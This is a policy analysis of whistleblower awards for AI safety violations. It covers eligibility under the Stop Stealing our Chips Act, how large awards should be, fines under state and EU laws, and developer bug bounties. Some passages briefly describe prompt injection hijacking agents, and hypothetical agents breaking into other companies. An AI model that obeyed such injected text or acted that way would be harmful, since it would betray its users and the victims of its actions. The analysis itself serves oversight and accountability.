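The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay only for reports of export-control violations, but it is a useful model because it sets out in detail which reports and which people qualify. The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026. According to the Congressional Record, senators had taken it from the Banking Committee by unanimous consent, and Senator Mike Rounds offered a substitute text.

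The bill has moved more slowly in the House. A committee there approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, according to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The House received the Senate's version on 21 May but had taken no further action on it by early June, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Representative Tom Kean, who sponsored the companion bill, then filed the programme's text as an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) on 18 June. Eastland did not list the bill among the chip measures for the annual defence bill in December. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before January.

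To earn an award, a person must give the Secretary of Commerce original information that leads to a fine. As with SEC awards, the information must be new to the authority and come from her own knowledge or analysis. She can't have taken it entirely from news reports or from government hearings, reports, audits or investigations, unless she was the source of the allegation. She must also come forward before any government official asks her for the information.

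The word "analysis" lets outsiders qualify. TechInsights, an independent research firm, discovered that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC appeared to have made a chip sold by Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions. TechInsights didn't need inside access to TSMC to find this out. But according to Grunewald, TechInsights told TSMC, which then reported the violation to American authorities. Under the Senate's definition, the analysts could have lost their claim to an award because the Secretary would have learned of the violation from TSMC.

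An employee who tells her manager first runs the same risk. The SEC's rule on earlier internal reports can protect her claim, even if her company reports itself in the meantime, but the U.S. Senate's text has no such rule. This gives an employee who wants an award a reason to go to the government before telling the people who could stop the violation. If an AI developer's agents are about to break into another company, the developer could lose the days when it had the best chance of stopping them.

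The bill also limits awards to individuals, acting alone or jointly, so TechInsights could not have claimed one as a firm. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes a requirement that penalties exceed $1 million, but the version the Senate passed has no such threshold. The value of a tip therefore does not jump at $1 million, as it does under the SEC programme. Under the bill, the programme should reward information that leads to the forfeiture of property, but the rules for awards mention only fines. Someone whose tip led agents to seize smuggled chips, but not to fine the smuggler, would apparently receive nothing.

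### Compliance staff, auditors and the 120-day rule

A compliance officer is paid to find violations and get the company to correct them. If she could also collect a share of the fine, she might earn more by letting a problem grow than by fixing it. Colleagues might also stop bringing her their concerns if they thought she would report those concerns to the government for an award. But excluding her could mean losing important reports. Complaints from across the company reach her, so she may be the only person who knows that managers have ignored several of them.

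The Senate's bill denies awards for information that a person obtained through certain jobs. This rule covers leaders of entities that handle internal reports of violations for the offender, employees of entities that conduct the offender's compliance or internal audits, and accountants on some engagements that securities law requires. The bill also excludes federal employees acting within their duties and anyone named on certain sanctions and export blacklists. An employee of a blacklisted company can still claim an award unless a list names her personally.

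Three exceptions restore the right to an award for those whom the bill disqualifies because of their jobs:

1. She reasonably believed that telling the Secretary was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause significant financial harm.
2. She reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation.
3. At least 120 days have passed since she gave the information to her supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer.

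The 120 days give a company time to correct the problem before its own compliance staff can profit from reporting it. The bill leaves unclear whether the 120 days must pass before an employee goes to the government or only before the Secretary pays her. The first reading delays her report by four months, during which somebody else may file first. Under the second, she can report at once and wait for the money. The second reading seems much better for urgent dangers, and a drafter could settle the question in a few words.

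A four-month wait is long compared with the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted three days. Under the stricter reading, a compliance officer who had warned her superiors on 20 June would have had to wait until 18 October. She might qualify sooner under the financial-harm exception, because a break-in can be expensive for its victim. But that exception fits badly when the danger is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, so an AI law would need to cover deaths and injuries as well.

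An agency that decides for itself which reports and people qualify may face objections, as the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) did after it proposed rules for its award programme in April 2026. The programme covers sanctions evasion as well as money laundering, so it can already cover some chip smuggling, although a civil penalty from BIS alone doesn't count. National Law Review's *Help Save the AML Whistleblower Program* (2026) sets out the objections of the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto and the National Whistleblower Center, which sent FinCEN a 76-page comment.

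The objectors say that FinCEN would disqualify corporate compliance officers and foreign officials, although Congress excluded neither. They add that since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, agencies can no longer read a statute beyond its plain meaning. The firm represents whistleblowers and would benefit from wider eligibility, but its point about compliance officers is strong. Banks employ them to notice suspicious payments, so a programme against money laundering loses some of its best sources if it refuses to pay them. FinCEN also has a good argument, because a bank officer who can earn millions by reporting a violation has less reason to prevent it. The Senate's 120-day rule seems better than either a complete bar or no bar.

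FinCEN's critics also object to a rule that, by their account, would require an informant to file a particular government form before telling her employer, a journalist or a foreign police force. An employee who naturally went to her manager first could lose the award. The chips bill requires only that she come forward before an official requests the information. For AI, requiring the form first would be hard to defend, because the developer can often stop a dangerous test faster than any authority.

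The arguments for and against paying foreign officials are more evenly balanced. An official who sells what he learns in office may be breaking his duty to his own government, and foreign governments may cooperate less if the United States pays their staff. But smuggling often happens abroad, where American investigators cannot see it. IAPS notes that an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people over the smuggling of AI servers worth $390 million. The Senate's bill expressly makes people who are not US citizens eligible and does not exclude foreign officials.

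### People who took part in the violation

Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, told the American government how the Swiss bank helped wealthy clients hide money from the tax authorities. UBS agreed in 2009 to pay $780 million. Birkenfeld had pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and prosecutors said he had held back his own dealings with a rich client. A court sentenced him to 40 months in prison. In September 2012, weeks after his release, the Internal Revenue Service paid him $104 million.

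The tax authority could pay Birkenfeld because the law it applies denies an award only to someone convicted for having "planned and initiated" the wrongdoing, and he had taken part in a scheme that others designed. Many people find it offensive for an offender to leave prison and become rich, and the possibility of an award could make taking part in a crime look less risky. But secret schemes rarely have innocent witnesses, so excluding everyone who took part would leave few people able to report them. Awards for participants can also break up a conspiracy, since each member has to worry that another will report first.

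The chips bill does not bar people who took part in the violation from receiving an award. The Secretary may consider the accuracy, relevance, timeliness and usefulness of the information, but the bill does not list the informant's own guilt as a factor. A broker who had arranged illegal shipments could therefore seek up to 30 percent of the fine on the buyer. Awards are discretionary, so the Secretary could refuse to pay, but the broker would not know in advance.

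At an AI developer, the distinction between planning a violation and taking part in one would be important. An engineer who switched off a monitoring system on her manager's orders has taken part, but she may be the only person who can prove the order existed. A law that excluded her from awards would protect the manager. Denying awards to people who planned the violation, and reducing them for others according to their responsibility, would still bring in most of the information. Someone would have to decide who planned what, though, and the engineer and the manager would each have reason to blame the other.

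### Illegally obtained evidence

The Senate's bill bars payment for information that a person obtained by "any means that violates Federal or State criminal law". Without such a rule, the government would be offering money for information obtained by burglary or hacking. AI adds another danger, because an employee who copied a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) to prove a claim could expose the whole model to theft.

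The three exceptions weaken this rule considerably because they apply to criminally obtained information as well as to compliance staff. An employee who broke into a colleague's account could give what she found to her supervisor, wait 120 days and become eligible. IAPS suggests that the exceptions may be too broad and should perhaps cover only people excluded because of their jobs. This change would be sensible because telling a supervisor about stolen documents does not make the theft less harmful.

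A strict ban would also lose information, because an employee often can't tell whether copying an internal file is a crime, and her employer has an interest in calling it one. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, as the institute describes it, gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity therefore doesn't cover someone who reports a serious AI danger that breaks no law. A legislature that paid for such reports would need to extend the immunity too, or the awards would encourage engineers to risk prosecution.

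### Competitors and people who create the fault

A competitor profits when a rival loses customers or has to delay a model, and an award would add to that profit. Competitors therefore have a reason to make weak accusations, particularly if an investigation alone would slow the rival down. But they also have the expertise to recognise violations that most people would miss, and their motive is at least easy to see. Grunewald mentions a report by Hindenburg Research, a short seller (a firm that profits when share prices fall), which alleged that the server maker Supermicro had supplied a distributor in Russia despite sanctions. A short seller's interest in bad news does not affect whether shipping records are accurate.

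The chips bill does not exclude a competitor's employees. This seems right where others can check the evidence, for example by taking apart a chip or reproducing a model's behaviour. Including these employees is riskier when their claims are about what happened inside a rival. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let companies acquire secrets by hiring one another's staff. Protecting only reports made to a confidential government office would remove most of that advantage.

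Someone might also create a violation to report it. Grunewald considers this unlikely because the conspirators would lose money, and IAPS makes the same argument. If they staged a violation that drew a $10 million fine, they would pay $10 million and receive between $1 million and $3 million. The argument works whenever the same people bear the fine and share the award, as long as the award is smaller than the fine.

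Grunewald acknowledges that an employee who causes her employer to break the rules gains sF, her share of the fine, without bearing the fine herself. He knows of no case of this in other successful programmes, and adds that an attempt would reveal a weakness in the company's compliance. These points are less reassuring for AI than for export paperwork, because a staged AI failure could release a dangerous model or let agents attack a stranger.

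Paying a fixed sum for reproduced behaviour, without fining anyone, removes even the protection that Grunewald's arithmetic gives, because conspirators lose nothing by staging a fault. An engineer who builds a test environment could leave a channel open between agents, wait for them to use it and claim a bounty. A rule could exclude anyone who deliberately created the fault, and records of who changed the software would help to enforce it. Excluding people who contributed by mistake would be a bad idea, because the person who misconfigured the environment is likely to understand the problem first and would then have a reason to hide it.

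### People whose job is to find dangers

AI safety researchers and outside evaluators resemble auditors in some ways, and it is unclear which of them the chips bill would exclude. The bill disqualifies an employee of "an entity that conducts compliance or internal audits" for the offender. An outside group that tests a model before release might be such an entity, especially if a law required the test. The rule is less clear for a researcher inside the company. If a developer that audits itself counts as such an entity, the exclusion could disqualify its whole safety team, but if the phrase covers only separate firms, even the head of compliance might qualify for an award.

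Another condition could disqualify evaluators who work with governments. Under the bill, information is original only if the person provides it without a request from any official. An evaluator who found a danger while answering a government's questions would fail that test, even if nobody in government had suspected it.

SB 53 took almost the opposite approach by protecting employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are the people most likely to foresee one. If Congress copied the chips bill's exclusions into an AI award programme and courts read them broadly, the programme could refuse to pay the employees California protects.

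There are good reasons not to pay researchers for every danger they find. Their salaries already cover that work, and a researcher who stood to earn $6 million from a bad result might design tests to produce one. Developers would probably also give outside evaluators less access if each evaluator could collect part of a fine. But these evaluators may be the only people outside the company who see an unreleased model, so excluding them from awards entirely could leave some dangers unreported.

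A better rule would distinguish between finding a danger and revealing that a developer had concealed or ignored it. The researcher's pay would cover the finding and a written report to the developer. However alarming her results, she could claim an award only if the developer then broke a legal duty, for example by hiding the report from a regulator or releasing the model without a required correction. The developer's deadline to respond would depend on the urgency of the danger rather than being a uniform 120 days, and she could go to the authority immediately if people were at risk.

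People who are ineligible for an award can still be protected from retaliation. Under the Senate's text, compliance staff who can't claim money still count as whistleblowers, so their employers may not punish them for reporting. But the ban on retaliation concerns the terms and conditions of employment, so it may not protect an outside evaluator if a developer ends her contract or withdraws her access to its models. For this reason, the institute would protect contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers.

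## Setting the size and timing of the reward

If the fine for the missing safety test were $20 million, the engineer who reported it could receive up to $6 million. A well-paid AI engineer could lose so much by reporting that she would still be better off keeping quiet. The same $6 million might tempt someone else to make a false report. The award has to be large enough to persuade honest people to report, but not so large that lying becomes worthwhile.

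### Lower and upper limits

Let R be the award, q the chance that a true report earns it, and L what the reporter loses by coming forward, mostly in pay. If she cares only about money, and values a one-in-five chance of $5 million at $1 million, she reports when

qR ≥ L, or R ≥ L/q.

A false report has a smaller chance of success, e. Filing it costs c in time and legal fees, and there is a chance d that the authority exposes the lie and the reporter suffers a penalty P. Lying pays when

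eR > c + dP.

The award should therefore be at least L/q but no more than (c + dP)/e. It must also be smaller than the fine, or the offender and the reporter can stage a violation and share the profit. *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* (Garoupa and Klerman, 2010) describes a 1744 English statute that paid ten shillings to anyone who handed a beggar over to a magistrate. The beggar spent a few days in a house of correction, which seems to have bothered him less than losing a few shillings, so captors paid people to beg and split the reward with them.

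Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of $557,000 for Anthropic engineers, which can be used to estimate a rough lower limit for the award. Suppose reporting would cost an engineer three years' pay, or about $1.67 million, and a true report has a one-in-five chance of earning an award. To offset that loss on average, the award would have to be at least $1.67 million ÷ 0.2, or about $8.4 million. The fine would then have to be about $28 million if she received 30 percent of it, or about $84 million if she received 10 percent. The SEC's presumption in favour of the full 30 percent would not help her, because it applies only to awards of $5 million or less.

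Assuming a loss of three years' pay may be too pessimistic. The informants whom Dey and colleagues followed lost about 8.6 percent of their income each year. If the engineer lost the same share for ten years, L would be about $479,000, so the award would have to be $2.4 million and the fine $8 million. But if she lost three years' pay and also gave up $2 million in vested equity, roughly what Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI, the award would have to be about $18 million and the fine about $61 million.

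The chance of success is harder to estimate. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid awards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker. An engineer whose chance was 47 in 24,980 would need an award of nearly $900 million to break even. Her chance should be much better, because most tips are unhelpful and she has a test log, but one in five is still a guess. The formula also leaves out her dislike of risk. With an award of $8.4 million she would break even on average, but many people would refuse an 80 percent chance of losing three years' pay and receiving nothing.

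The same $8.4 million is worth about $84,000 to a false reporter with a 1 percent chance of success. A current employee would usually have a strong reason not to lie for that amount, since she too could lose three years' pay. The money is more tempting to someone who has already left the company, or who files anonymously through a lawyer who is paid only if the claim succeeds. If filing costs her $10,000 and the authority has a 10 percent chance of exposing her, the penalty would have to be as bad for her as losing more than about $735,000 to deter her. If the chance of exposure were 50 percent, about $147,000 would be enough.

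An award set at the minimum, L/q, makes a false report worth (e/q)L, which in this example is a twentieth of what the honest engineer loses. An authority that recognised more true reports could pay less for each one, which would also reduce the reward for lying. If q rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the engineer would need an award of $3.3 million rather than $8.4 million, and a false report would be worth $33,000. How an authority could improve these odds depends on how it checks reports.

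### The fines available under AI laws

The $28 million fine in the example is far above what American state laws allow. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the maximum fine under California's SB 53 at $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

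New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Legislators cut the maximum fine for a developer's first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for each later violation from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

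Fines in the EU can be much larger because they can rise with a company's turnover. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ganz and Koch note that AI companies often have revenue above $5 billion a year. At $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $150 million.

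None of these laws provides for awards, but the table shows what 30 percent of each maximum fine would be worth to the engineer. The last column multiplies that amount by her one-in-five chance of success. The result would have to reach $1.67 million for reporting to pay.

| Law | Maximum fine | 30 percent share | Expected value to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $300,000 | $60,000 |
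| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $900,000 | $180,000 |
| EU AI Act, provider with $5 billion turnover | $150 million | $45 million | $9 million |

Beri and Baker's proposal to pay more than 30 percent when sanctions are low would not solve the problem under SB 53. Even if the engineer received the entire $1 million fine, her expected gain would be $200,000. The state could add money from its treasury, but an $8.4 million award for reporting a violation that carries a $1 million fine would make staging violations profitable. Solving the problem therefore requires a higher fine or smaller losses for the reporter.

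Because California's maximum fine applies to each violation, several violations could produce a larger total. It would take 28 maximum fines to reach $28 million. An informant would also have a reason to exaggerate the number of violations, for instance by describing one missing test as a separate breach for each version of the model. The award would be harder to predict, because the Attorney General would have to decide how many violations there were and a court might disagree.

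The original RAISE Act would have come closer to paying the engineer enough. Its maximum fine for later violations was $30 million, and 30 percent of that is $9 million, slightly more than she needs. A first violation would still have brought her only $3 million. A legislature that wants to pay for reports may have to return to fines of that size. Congress could also replace parts of the state laws. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft, shared by Anthropic with members of Congress, that would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

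### What economic theory adds

An award below the fine creates an incentive to bribe the reporter to keep quiet, and an award above it creates an incentive to stage a violation. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, avoided both problems by setting the award equal to the fine. They proposed that private enforcers compete to investigate and prosecute offenders. As Landes and Posner describe the plan, a successful enforcer would keep the whole fine, and an unsuccessful one would have to reimburse the accused for defence costs. An offender then has no reason to pay more than the fine for silence, and the enforcer has no reason to accept less.

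The result depends on the reward rising dollar for dollar with the fine, and it takes little account of how much enforcement society wants. A public authority can save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily, but if the fine goes to whoever wins the case, a heavy fine attracts more enforcers. Garoupa and Klerman show that paying the maximum fine as a reward stops bribery in their model but draws too much effort into enforcement. They also show that competition can prevent bribery with a smaller reward if many enforcers know about the offence, because bribing one of them is useless if another will prosecute.

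Becker and Stigler were writing about enforcers who bring cases. Someone who only supplies information may accept far less. In *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) asks how an authority can deter violations with the smallest reward. His answer depends on the violator's gain relative to the sanction, what the reporter personally stands to lose and the chance that a report succeeds.

If a company gains a lot compared with the fine it risks, only a high chance of detection will deter it, so informants need larger rewards. A lesser violation may therefore need a larger reward than a serious one, because the law often punishes it more lightly. But no reward can deter a company that would gain more than the maximum fine. If releasing a model without a required test would earn a developer $5 million and the maximum fine is $1 million, the developer would profit even if it were certain to be fined.

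Givati also argues for paying more to people who have more to lose, such as young employees at a start-up rather than older employees about to retire from a car manufacturer. The rules that the SEC adopted in 2011 and the Internal Revenue Service in 2014 include none of his three factors. It would be hard to account fairly for what whistleblowers stand to lose. An agency that compensated them for lost income would pay a senior AI researcher more than a junior one for the same test log, but if it ignored lost income, the senior researcher might never come forward.

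*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) argues that, up to a point, the reward should rise with the chance that a false report will succeed. False reports weaken a company's incentive to obey the law, since it may be fined anyway. A higher reward can restore that incentive by bringing in relatively more true reports. By contrast, the upper limit of (c + dP)/e falls as e rises, because it is meant to keep out every purely self-interested liar, whereas Givati accepts some lies if companies still have more reason to obey. In his model, neither a higher personal cost nor a higher risk of false reports always justifies a larger reward.

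Givati's model has no court that can discover and punish a lie. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, add one that sometimes makes mistakes. In their basic version, an employee who loses the case suffers the penalty P whether or not she told the truth. An honest report succeeds with probability q and is worth qR − (1 − q)P − L, while a false report succeeds with probability e and is worth eR − (1 − e)P − L. Both include the loss from retaliation, L, because the company retaliates in either case. They assume the court is right more than half the time, so q is above one half and e is below it.

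Under these assumptions, R = P + 2L attracts true reports and deters false ones. With this reward, an honest report is worth (2q − 1)(P + L), which is positive, and a false report is worth (2e − 1)(P + L), which is negative. The reward must exceed the penalty because retaliation hurts honest reporters too. However, the rule fails for an engineer whose honest report has a one-in-five chance of success, since 2q − 1 is then negative and she stays quiet. The rule may suit cases strong enough to reach trial, but not a programme that drops most of its tips.

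In a more realistic version, the employee faces a separate trial for lying, with a penalty P if convicted. If that trial convicts an honest reporter with probability a and a liar with probability b, a safe award lies between 2L + aP and 2L + bP. This range is (b − a)P wide, so it shrinks to zero if the trial cannot distinguish honest reporters from liars. For the engineer, 2L is about $3.3 million. If the penalty were as bad for her as losing $1 million, and a and b were 5 percent and 60 percent, the award would have to be between about $3.4 million and $3.9 million. The first court would still have to be right more than half the time.

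An effective award is easier to set when courts judge reports accurately. Leaving retaliation aside, the ratio of the penalty to the award, P/R, must lie between e/(1 − e) and q/(1 − q), where e is the share of false reports that a court upholds and q is the share of true ones. Suppose a court upholds 80 percent of true reports and 10 percent of false ones. With an award of $1 million, any penalty between about $111,000 and $4 million works. If the court instead upholds 60 percent of true reports and 40 percent of false ones, the penalty must lie between about $667,000 and $1.5 million. Requiring stronger proof is not a reliable substitute for accuracy, because it makes true reports less likely to succeed as well as false ones.

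Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that large awards need criminal penalties for lying, since few employees could pay a fine of comparable size. They also warn against using awards in countries with unreliable courts. But their analysis assumes that the employee always knows whether the company broke the law. An engineer who sincerely misreads a test log would not expect a penalty for lying, so the threat would do little to make her more careful. If courts mistook such errors for lies, the penalties could deter people with good evidence from reporting it.

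In the same model, managers can offer the employee money after she complains internally. Suppose the court convicts 80 percent of guilty companies, the employee pays a penalty equal to the award if it doesn't convict, and the bribe costs nothing to arrange. The award must then exceed 4/3 of the fine to be worth more to her than any bribe the company would pay. An award that large would make staged violations profitable, so no award prevents both bribes and staging under these assumptions. The paper advises against requiring employees to report internally first, because this gives guilty managers a chance to make an offer. The advice is strongest when top managers committed the violation and weaker when they would want to stop it.

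All these calculations assume that reporters decide by comparing sums of money. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, compare several psychological theories of why employees report, and find that the best policy depends on which theory is right. That policy generally involves neither imposing the largest possible penalty nor pursuing every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing. Their model contains no monetary rewards, so it cannot be used to calculate R, but it casts doubt on the idea that larger fines always help. An engineer who would otherwise report out of conscience might hesitate if a larger fine would put her colleagues out of work, even though it would also increase her award.

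### Why a larger award can delay a warning

An award that grows with the fine can make waiting profitable. Suppose the $28 million fine would increase by $1 million for each month that the violation continued. Waiting a month would add $300,000 to the engineer's $8.4 million award. With a 1 percent chance that someone else would report first, her expected loss from waiting would be only about $84,000. But if 30 colleagues knew and each independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting that month, the chance that at least one would report would be about 26 percent. Her expected loss would then be about $2.2 million, far more than the $300,000 she could gain.

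The SEC takes delay into account when it sets an informant's percentage of the fine. It considers whether she knew the facts but failed to take reasonable steps to report or prevent the violation, whether she came forward only after learning of an investigation, and whether she had a legitimate reason to wait. But it cannot pay a qualifying informant less than 10 percent. If the fine more than tripled while she waited, 10 percent of it would be more than 30 percent of the original fine.

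One solution would be to base the award on the fine the company would have owed at the end of a short checking period, starting when the employee first had the evidence. Any later growth in the fine would not increase her award. Records of who opened the test log could help establish when she first had the evidence. The checking period should not be too short, because an employee who loses money for every day she spends verifying her claim will file before she is sure.

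People also delay when no award is on offer. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 67 percent of whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A year's delay may be tolerable for a fraud that lasts three years, the median among the continuing cases with a known end date. It is far too long for an AI system that can break into another company in three days. Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts. That deadline would apply regardless of how much anyone expects the fine to grow.

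A problem remains even if the award does not grow. An engineer who learns that her manager plans to skip the test can warn the company, which may prevent the violation and therefore the fine, or she can wait for the violation and report it to the authority. Iwasaki's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* models this choice and finds that, as the outside reward increases, the probability of internal reporting first rises, then falls to zero. An employee who prevents the crime gives up the chance of a reward but avoids the personal burden of reporting it to an authority. When the reward is very large, most employees would give up too much by preventing the crime.

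The range of useful awards can be narrow, as in the earlier example. If the engineer loses nothing by warning internally and cares only about money, she prefers prevention when qR is less than L but reports a completed violation only when qR is at least L, so no single award would persuade her to do both. If she would also give up a year's pay to see the violation prevented, she would prefer prevention for awards below about $11.1 million and still report a completed violation for awards above $8.4 million. Her moral motives therefore make it possible to pay for detection without discouraging prevention.

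Large awards may also affect how managers behave. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. In the model, managers are willing to share what they know when rewards are moderate but withhold it when rewards are very large, so fewer people can fix or report the defect. The result is theoretical and depends on managers learning of the problem before workers do. At an AI developer, the engineer who runs a test often sees the result before any manager, but managers could still keep teams from comparing results.

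Fear of reports may also affect whom a company hires. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) considers an employer that might turn away a productive worker because she could later report a violation. The model has one employer and one potential employee, so it gives little indication of how common this would be. A developer that needs safety researchers to build its products would find it expensive to avoid them, but one that hires them mainly to satisfy a regulator might hire fewer.

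It is also hard to decide how much to pay for an early report. SB 53's fines depend on severity, so a warning that prevents an accident may reduce the fine that would fund the engineer's share. Paying for avoided harm would require someone to estimate that harm. If a release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage, stopping it would avoid an expected $1 million in damage, and a 30 percent share would be $300,000. If another expert put the chance at 1 in 100, the share would be $3 million. Because the release was stopped, nobody could find out which estimate was better. There is also little experience to guide these estimates, because according to Baker Botts, no AI accident in the leading companies' disclosed incident reports has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

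A legislature could avoid the estimate by setting a fixed fine for skipping the test, whether or not an accident followed. The engineer would receive a share of that fine. If the developer then released the model or caused harm, it would owe more, but the additional fine would not increase her award, so she would gain nothing by waiting for an accident. This approach works only for duties that a developer can breach before anyone suffers harm, such as running a test, keeping a monitor switched on or investigating a written warning.

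### Choosing the form of the award

The choice between a percentage, a fixed sum and a capped percentage matters most when fines vary widely. A severity-based award depends on how serious the authority judges the violation to be, rather than on the fine. The table compares the four types of award at fines of $1 million, $28 million (the fine the engineer needs) and $150 million. The amounts for the fixed sum and the cap are illustrative.

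| Form of award | $1 million fine | $28 million fine | $150 million fine | What a reporter gains by exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent of the fine | $300,000 | $8.4 million | $45 million | A share of any larger fine |
| Fixed at $8.4 million | $8.4 million | $8.4 million | $8.4 million | Nothing more, once the violation qualifies |
| 30 percent, capped at $10 million | $300,000 | $8.4 million | $10 million | A share of any larger fine, up to about $33 million |
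| Severity-based | Depends on the grade | Depends on the grade | Depends on the grade | A higher grade |

An award set as a percentage of the fine is simple and always smaller than the fine. But under a law like the EU's, the award would rise with the developer's turnover, even if the informant lost no more and her evidence was no better. If the award were 30 percent of a $150 million fine, a false report with a 1 percent chance of success would be worth $450,000 on average. To deter such reports, penalties for lying would have to rise with the size of the accused company, which would be hard to justify to an employee of a large one.

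A fixed award does not depend on the size of the fine, but much more depends on whether the violation qualifies, because a doubtful case brings either the full sum or nothing. A sum large enough to persuade the engineer to report exceeds the smaller fines, which makes staging a violation profitable, while a sum safely below those fines will not persuade her. Fixed awards therefore suit informants who risk little by reporting, such as outsiders who examine a product.

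Awards based on severity could pay more for reporting a hidden danger than for reporting a late form. But an official would have to grade each violation, and the informant would have a financial incentive to argue for a higher grade. Published grades based on facts, such as which required test the developer skipped, would leave less to argue about than grades based on how much harm the developer might have caused.

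For AI violations, a capped percentage of the fine seems the best general choice, provided fines are large enough and later harm does not increase the award. A $10 million cap would limit the expected value of a false report with a 1 percent chance of success to $100,000, regardless of the company's size. But that cap would be too low for an engineer who stood to lose $2 million in equity and three years' pay, since she would need about $18 million.

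Protecting the whistleblower's pay and equity would be safer than raising the cap, which would also rise for people who file false reports. If an anti-retaliation law reliably restored two of the three years' pay in the original example, her loss would fall to $557,000. She would then need an award of about $2.8 million and a fine of about $9.3 million, and a false report would be worth about $28,000 instead of $84,000.

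## Bounties that an AI developer pays for reports about its own systems

An AI developer can pay for reports about its own systems without waiting for a law, a violation or a fine. It publishes a list of faults it wants to know about and pays people who can demonstrate one. These bounties can therefore cover dangers for which a sanction-share award would pay nothing. But the developer has the most to lose from a bad result, and it also writes the list, tests each claim, sets the payment and often decides what the finder may publish.

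Software companies have paid for reports of security flaws for decades, but AI developers began paying for reports of dangerous model behaviour much more recently. In mid-2024, OpenAI offered no money for such reports, apart from possible rewards for academic research. That August, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, although Anthropic was already rewarding some researchers by invitation.

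### From report to payment

Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker read ChatGPT users' private conversations. The security firm Parameter found the flaw in October 2026 and reported it to OpenAI's bounty programme on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced it and, on 21 October, raised its severity grade from P2 to the more urgent P1. By 26 October OpenAI had blocked the attack in the web version of ChatGPT. Parameter published its account two days later, and OpenAI paid the firm $5,000.

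This was a security flaw rather than dangerous behaviour by a model, but reports of either kind go through much the same steps. The developer first decides which faults are in scope. When a report arrives, its staff try to reproduce the fault, grade its severity, and decide what to pay and what the finder may publish. The developer can make its record look better at any of these steps, by leaving embarrassing faults out of scope, giving up on reproducing a fault after a few attempts, grading a serious fault as minor, or rejecting a report without giving reasons. The staff can do this without lying, and may believe that they are being strict with weak claims.

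OpenAI did the opposite when it raised the grade of Parameter's report, but the software developer Simon Willison thought the $5,000 payment might be low for a flaw this serious. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* describes OpenAI's earlier rewards as low compared with its competitors'. OpenAI had increased them by early November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and that bonuses can now raise the largest reward from $100,000 to $172,000. OpenAI also promised to top up bounties from the previous 30 days if they would have been higher under the new scale, so Parameter may have been due more than $5,000.

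One of the bonuses rewards loyalty. In an example from Punto Informatico, the top loyalty tier adds about $22,000 to the largest reward. That gives an established participant a reason not to quarrel with OpenAI over a rejected claim.

A developer has good reasons to run a security bounty honestly. If it cheats researchers, they may stop looking for flaws or sell what they find, and unfixed flaws would harm its customers. These reasons are weaker for dangerous model behaviour, because the people harmed may not be customers, the fault may have no quick fix, and admitting it could delay a profitable release. Anthropic lists its bounty programme among the measures it uses to meet its safety standard. A successful claim therefore helps Anthropic improve its safeguards, but is also evidence that they may fall short of the standard.

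### What the developers pay for

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public on 25 March. The first of its three main categories covers AI agents that take harmful actions, including through prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks someone else's agent. The other two cover leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account controls, so they protect the company at least as much as the public. Jailbreaks, which get a model to produce what its safeguards should block, are out of scope. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, the fault must be in an active product and have a clear fix, because the programme aims to pay for "bug fixes". The maximum reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

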